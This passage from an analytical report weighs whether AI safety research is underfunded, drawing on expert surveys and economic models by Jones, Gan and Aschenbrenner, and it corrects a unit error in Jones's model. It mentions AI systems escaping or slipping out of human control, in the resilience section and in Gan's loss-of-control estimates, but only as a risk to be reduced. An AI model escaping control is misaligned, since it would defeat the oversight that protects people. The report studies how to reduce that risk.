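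That is a good reason to expect disappointing results from a sudden increase in spending. It is a weaker objection to a gradual increase, because money can also pay for training, and higher salaries can attract researchers from capabilities work. The survey is also from May 2025, before AI agents accounted for most of the hours of research at Anthropic. Agents may have eased the shortage of programmers but not the shortage of people who can choose good experiments and judge the results.

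### Unlikely catastrophes and better defences

People who think catastrophe is very unlikely have a stronger objection, because they disagree about *b* itself. Suppose the risk and the reduction that research can achieve are both a tenth of what the example assumes. Then *b* falls to $1 billion, and a company that followed the formula would spend $50 million, still a twentieth of the right amount. But Anthropic's safety research already costs an estimated $1.3–2.1 billion a year, so on this view Anthropic alone would be spending more than the whole world should.

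The argument therefore fails for anyone who thinks the risk is low enough, whatever the safety share is. AI researchers' estimates vary widely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey conducted in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The mean was 9%, and one respondent in ten gave at least 25%. But *b* depends on how far research could reduce the risk, and someone could put the risk at 25% while thinking that research would barely change it.

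Others accept that the risks are serious but would spend any extra money elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad set of defences in which alignment is "only one part". They call societal resilience the most neglected part today, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by fixing vulnerable software or spotting a disease outbreak early. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case making a few companies' models safe would leave the risks from many others.

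If resilience halved the damage from a catastrophe, it would also halve the value of preventing one, so *b* would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. But resilience is largely a public good too, and an AI company captures even less of the benefit of a better disease-surveillance system than of its own alignment research. The objection by Kapoor and colleagues is a reason for governments and donors to think hard about where to put their money, but not a reason to believe that companies fund enough safety research. Resilience and safety research could easily both be underfunded.

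Resilience also helps more with some dangers than others. Hospitals and software patches can limit the damage from a criminal using a capable AI model, but they would probably do less against a system that had escaped control and could adapt to each defence.

### Slowing down instead

Some critics think larger safety teams wouldn't make AI development safe. Kokotajlo told Axios that he doesn't believe companies can scale AI safely. A reader of *How much of AI labs research is safety* argued that the world would be slightly safer if the companies had no safety teams at all, because the teams can't prevent extinction and it would be easier to get the companies shut down without them. On this view, *b* is zero or negative. The compute share doesn't help settle this dispute, which is about what safety research has achieved.

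Gan's model offers some support for the view that the speed of development matters more than the share spent on safety. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the three companies race. Requiring all of them to spend 25% of their compute on safety, up from 5%, lowers it to 53.6%. Putting the same limit on capabilities research at all three lowers it to 4.1%, by lengthening the last and most dangerous stage of development from 18 months to 69. The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the individual percentages, though it also depends on assumptions about how safety research works.

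But delay helps in the model only because safety research continues during the extra time. A year of research at the ordinary 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If researchers learned nothing in that year, slowing down would only expose people to risky systems for longer, so the model is a poor argument for closing the safety teams.

Slowing down has the same incentive problem as safety research. A company that slows down loses customers to its rivals, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits, yet under some conditions the only equilibrium is for both to race forever.

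Voluntary commitments have mostly not addressed how fast companies develop AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no speed limit. The audits might lead to more safety work, but in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

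### Evidence about the next dollar

The theory gives a reason to expect underspending, but confirming it requires evidence about what extra research would achieve. The most direct evidence would be good projects that companies refused to fund. OpenAI's leaders reportedly turned down many of the Superalignment team's requests for compute. For Google DeepMind, the only evidence is a second-hand report from Finke, who knows safety researchers there and wrote that they seemed to have more difficulty getting resources.

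Complaints like these are weak evidence by themselves, because nearly every research team wants more chips than it gets. A refusal matters if the project would have reduced risk enough to justify the chips it needed. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the team proposed and what someone else did with the chips. The OpenAI case is more informative than most because the company's 20% pledge suggests that its leaders once thought the work justified that much compute.

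Another sign would be rivals using a company's published safety results, since a company rarely gets paid for that. The known examples are mostly anecdotal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that companies have extensively refined some methods from earlier research, and that these methods remain central to current frontier systems. One of Finke's readers wrote that many developers are still good about publishing safety work with commercial uses. Finke also mentioned that critics might call some of OpenAI's alignment work derivative of Anthropic's, citing the two companies' policies for handling dangerous capabilities as an example.

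If that criticism is fair, OpenAI got some of the benefit of Anthropic's work without paying for it, which helps safety but weakens Anthropic's incentive to do such work. But two companies can also arrive at similar policies independently. Even clear proof of copying would show only that *s* is below 100%, not how much more research is worth doing.

In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 70% of the 1,329 experts who answered the question thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did. The survey defined such research broadly, including policy research as well as work on extinction risks. Some respondents also saw research on bias listed as an example, but this made no significant difference to their answers.

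A large majority in favor of more safety research is some evidence that more is needed, though the question made it easy to say yes. It didn't mention what society would have to give up, and respondents may not have known how much safety research was already going on. Only 15% of the people contacted took part in the survey, so those who worry about AI could be overrepresented. Most respondents who wanted more safety research also didn't seem to want a slowdown, since 35% of those asked about speed preferred slower progress over the next five years and 38% preferred faster.

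*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety research and which arguments changed their minds. The results could help explain why experts disagree about *b*, but the survey didn't cover how much anyone should spend. *Expert Survey* is more relevant because it had researchers rate 105 areas of research for importance and tractability. Its ratings could help a funder choose between projects, but not decide how many to fund.

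In the 2023 survey, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in AI, and 57% thought it harder than other problems. Yet they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. This result counts against the 70%, and it is closer to the question of whether too little is spent because it compares one use of a researcher's time with another. The answers may have changed since 2023, now that researchers have more capable models to study.

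## How much do economic models say should be spent?

How much to spend depends on how big the risk is, how much avoiding it is worth, and how much of it each dollar of research removes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, guesses all three to estimate what share of national income the United States should spend. Gan leaves out the second and calculates how a single company should divide its chips. Their guesses about what research achieves per dollar differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

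### A share of national income

Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. The comparison is rough because people who stayed at home were largely protecting themselves, whereas much of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe goes to other countries.

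In the model, one decision-maker chooses what share of income to give up each year for ten years. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The baseline has four assumptions:

- With no spending, the chance of extinction is 1%.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- A full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part.
- A life is worth 180 years of average consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000.

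Jones lowers the 180 years of income to about 122, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and the model discounts the future by 1% a year. The avoidable risk is 0.5%, so eliminating it is worth 0.5% × 122, or 0.61 years of income.

The best share of GDP to spend each year, *s*, then solves

e^(*as*) = *a* × 0.61 × (1 − *s*)².

The effectiveness of spending, *a*, equals −10 × ln(1 − *ξ*), where *ξ* is the fraction of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. The left side rises with spending because each dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side falls because giving up income hurts more when people have less left.

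When *ξ* is one half, *a* is 6.93, and both sides of the equation equal about 3.0 at *s* = 15.8%, which would be $4.9 trillion a year. If a year's GDP removes only a quarter of the avoidable risk, rather than half, *a* falls to 2.88 and *s* to 11.3%.

That stability depends on the initial risk. If it is 0.5% instead of 1%, the same halving lowers optimal spending from 8.3% of GDP to zero, because even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. More effective spending can also lower the optimal amount. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the avoidable risk, the optimal share is 12.5%, because less money is enough to remove most of that risk.

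Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the main assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These figures don't count future generations. Giving weight to just one future generation, the same size as today's population, raises the baseline recommendation to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the distant future.

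In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### The cost is ten times too low

The percentages are far too high on the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. It would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth 0.41 years of income if a life is valued at 122 years of income. Even removing all the avoidable risk would be worth 0.61 years of income.

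The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. In the March 2025 version, the equation measures the benefit in years of income but the cost as a share of ten years' income, so spending looks ten times cheaper than it is. The paper's introduction uses consistent units in its estimate that a benefit worth about a year's GDP could justify spending 5% of GDP a year for 20 years.

Correcting the equation means dividing its right side by ten. At the baseline, the right side is then at most 0.42 and the left side is at least 1, so the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount would be 15.8% again if the risk of extinction were 10% instead of 1%. A 5% risk, the long-run median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, gives 8.3%. The correction would also change many of the positive results in the simulations to zero.

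Zero isn't a sensible recommendation either, because it follows from the baseline's odd assumption that removing a quarter of the total risk takes a year's GDP, about $31 trillion. Safety research might cost vastly less. The table shows the calculation redone in consistent units for a range of costs, still assuming that half of the total risk is avoidable. Each further halving of the avoidable risk costs as much as the first.

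| Cost of halving the avoidable risk | Best US spending per year, 1% risk | Best US spending per year, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion |
| $1 trillion | $370 billion | $600 billion |
| $10 trillion | $360 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| $31 trillion (the paper's baseline) | Nothing | $2.6 trillion |

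If research is cheap, it is worth removing nearly all of the avoidable risk, whether the total risk is 1% or 5%. The size of the risk becomes decisive when research is very expensive. People who argue about the probability of doom may therefore be focusing on a number that matters less for setting a research budget than the cost of the research.

### Why richer societies should spend more

The $10 million is a value for today's Americans, and it should rise as they get richer. Another purchase adds less to the life of someone who already has a lot, but another year of life lets them enjoy everything they have. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) builds a model around this idea. In an example from an earlier draft (Aschenbrenner, 2019), a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, and doubling consumption raises that ratio to about 6.5 under the assumed preferences.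 A richer society should therefore move a larger share of its workers and scientists into safety, even though this slows the growth of consumption.

The draft also gives a reason to distrust fixed safety shares. In the model, the danger at any time is proportional to

(consumption)^*ε* ÷ (safety)^*β*,

where "safety" is the output of everyone working to reduce the danger. The illustration sets *ε* at 0.4 and *β* at 0.3. If an economy doubles in size and keeps the same safety share, both quantities double and the danger rises by 7%. To keep the danger level, safety output would have to grow about two and a half times whenever consumption doubled.

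Those exponents are guesses. Aschenbrenner looked for "good data on safety spending" and found none. The model covers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI, and it indicates the direction in which spending should move but not the amount. It is best known for suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to be willing to pay for sufficient safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), an updated version, adds that if some risky technology already exists, faster progress can lower the total risk by bringing both wealth and technical solutions sooner.

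Carl Shulman objects, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that the model treats humanity as a single decision-maker. Countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and companies because they fear losing to a rival, however rich they are. Growing wealth alone may therefore not bring the extra safety spending.

### Dividing a company's chips

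Gan asks a narrower question, whether a company that puts more compute into safety research should divert chips used to serve customers or chips used for capabilities research.

The company starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. As in the AI Futures Project's example, getting from AI that can do all coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way.

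At any moment, the danger is

(danger from using AI this capable + danger from making it more capable) × e^(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Whenever *S* grows by 0.69, all later danger halves. At the starting 5% share, *S* grows by 0.086 a month. If *H* is the danger added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

A regulator chooses the split that minimizes this chance, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late.

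Taking chips from customers immediately reduces the service they get but delays nothing. If the chips come from capabilities research instead, progress slows, and safety knowledge has more time to build up before AI becomes very dangerous. At the point where Gan compares the two, each chip taken from research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers. But slower progress also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will release when it is finished.

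How much that second delay matters depends on whether customers could use those chips:

- If they could use all of them at once, taking a chip from research costs customers 68% more than taking it from them directly. That is too much to pay for 25% more safety, so customers are the cheaper source.
- If they could use none of them, taking a chip from research costs customers 6% less. Research is then cheaper and also removes more danger.

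The break-even point comes when customers could use 63.5% of the company's compute after capabilities research ends. In the two cases above, customers could use 95% and 45% of it.

The best source of extra safety compute can also depend on how the company already splits its compute. A company with more than 64% in capabilities research loses little time by giving up a research chip, so the extra should come from research however much compute customers could use. Gan reports from Anthropic's prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capabilities research. But the other 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be above or below 64%. The 27% bound does suggest that half to three quarters was a reasonable range for R&D's share,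 which this report used earlier to estimate Anthropic's safety research spending in dollars.

If customers pay and the company holds its safety share constant, the 11.5% limit allows it to raise safety research from 5% to 14.8% of all compute, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending most of the extra compute early lowers the chance further. In the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5% by the time AI is halfway to the final level, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

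Early research helps more because it reduces the danger at every later stage. Customers also lose less when research is done early, because the models they go without are weaker and they give up fewer chips than they would later.

Gan chose the 11.5% limit, so the model doesn't determine how much society should give up. Tripling the limit lowers the chance of catastrophe to 36%, and multiplying it by six lowers the chance to 30% if only customers lose compute. At that higher limit, customers have so little compute left that it makes sense to cut capabilities research too, which lowers the chance to 21%. To choose between these limits, a regulator would need to weigh the value of avoiding a catastrophe against the value of the lost service.

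### Current spending beside these amounts

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. Nobody has a national total for safety research to compare with this. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each spent the $1.3–2.1 billion a year estimated for Anthropic, a generous assumption, the five companies would together spend $6.5–10.5 billion, or 2–3% of the $310 billion. The independent groups' $133 million would add little to that.

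The corrected version of Jones's model, assuming a 1% risk, implies that $10 billion a year is too little if halving the avoidable risk costs between about $10 billion and $13 trillion. Current spending may already be enough if the cost is below that range, and even the first dollar isn't worth spending if the cost is above it. Because the range is so wide, underspending looks likely, but the shortfall could be anything up to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

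The $310 billion includes anything people give up to reduce the risk, so it shouldn't be read as a research budget. In the pandemic, Jones counts mostly lost output. The nearest equivalent for AI is the cost of delay, which the estimates of safety spending leave out.

To match Gan's constant 14.8% of all compute, Anthropic would need to raise its share three- to fivefold, from 3–4.5%. At its third-quarter rate of spending, that would be about $5.9 billion a year instead of $1.2–1.8 billion. But the schedule in the model begins only once AI can do all coding, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a company that hasn't reached that point.

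### Nobody knows what a dollar of research buys

A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude) asked what Jones had assumed about "how much AI risk reduction you get per dollar". Jones's simulations use a guessed range that isn't based on data. At the low end, spending has no effect, and at the high end, spending a year's GDP removes 99% of the avoidable risk.

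Gan's estimate of how productive safety research is rests on the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates the productivity needed for the pause to have that effect. At that productivity, a year of research at 5% of compute removes almost two thirds of all later danger. For a company with Anthropic's compute bill, 5% is about $2 billion a year. In Jones's baseline, removing only a quarter of the danger costs $31 trillion.

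Most of that gap exists because two people chose different numbers for something nobody has measured. There is a good reason for the rest. The researchers in Gan's model work in the last months before AI becomes most dangerous, when they have highly capable systems to study, and half of what they learn requires no dedicated compute.

Gan also tests what happens if safety research is more or less productive than in the baseline, while the danger it has to reduce stays the same. In each row below, the company raises its safety share from 5% to 14.5% at customers' expense.

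| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe with a 5% safety share | With a 14.5% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Half of the baseline | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times the baseline | 51.1% | 30.7% |

The same sacrifice by customers lowers the risk by 17 percentage points in the baseline case, but by only about one point if research is a quarter as productive. The fall in risk from 75% to 51% under the best schedule is therefore only as reliable as the judgement about the pause.

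The true effect could even be negative. The commenter on the forum post noted that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. In both models, more safety work always adds protection, which excludes this possibility, although Gan considers cases in which it also speeds up capabilities.

Other unmeasured inputs include the size of the risk, how much of it anyone could remove, and how quickly the returns to research diminish. The choice between taking chips from customers and taking them from capabilities research depends heavily on how customers value service. If extra service loses its value faster than Gan assumes in the baseline, capabilities research becomes the cheaper source, even when customers could use every chip it releases.

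Both models also leave out competition, since each has a single decision-maker. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that race each other and divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market. A subsidy meant for safety research could therefore increase the risk if a company responded by moving its own money into speed.
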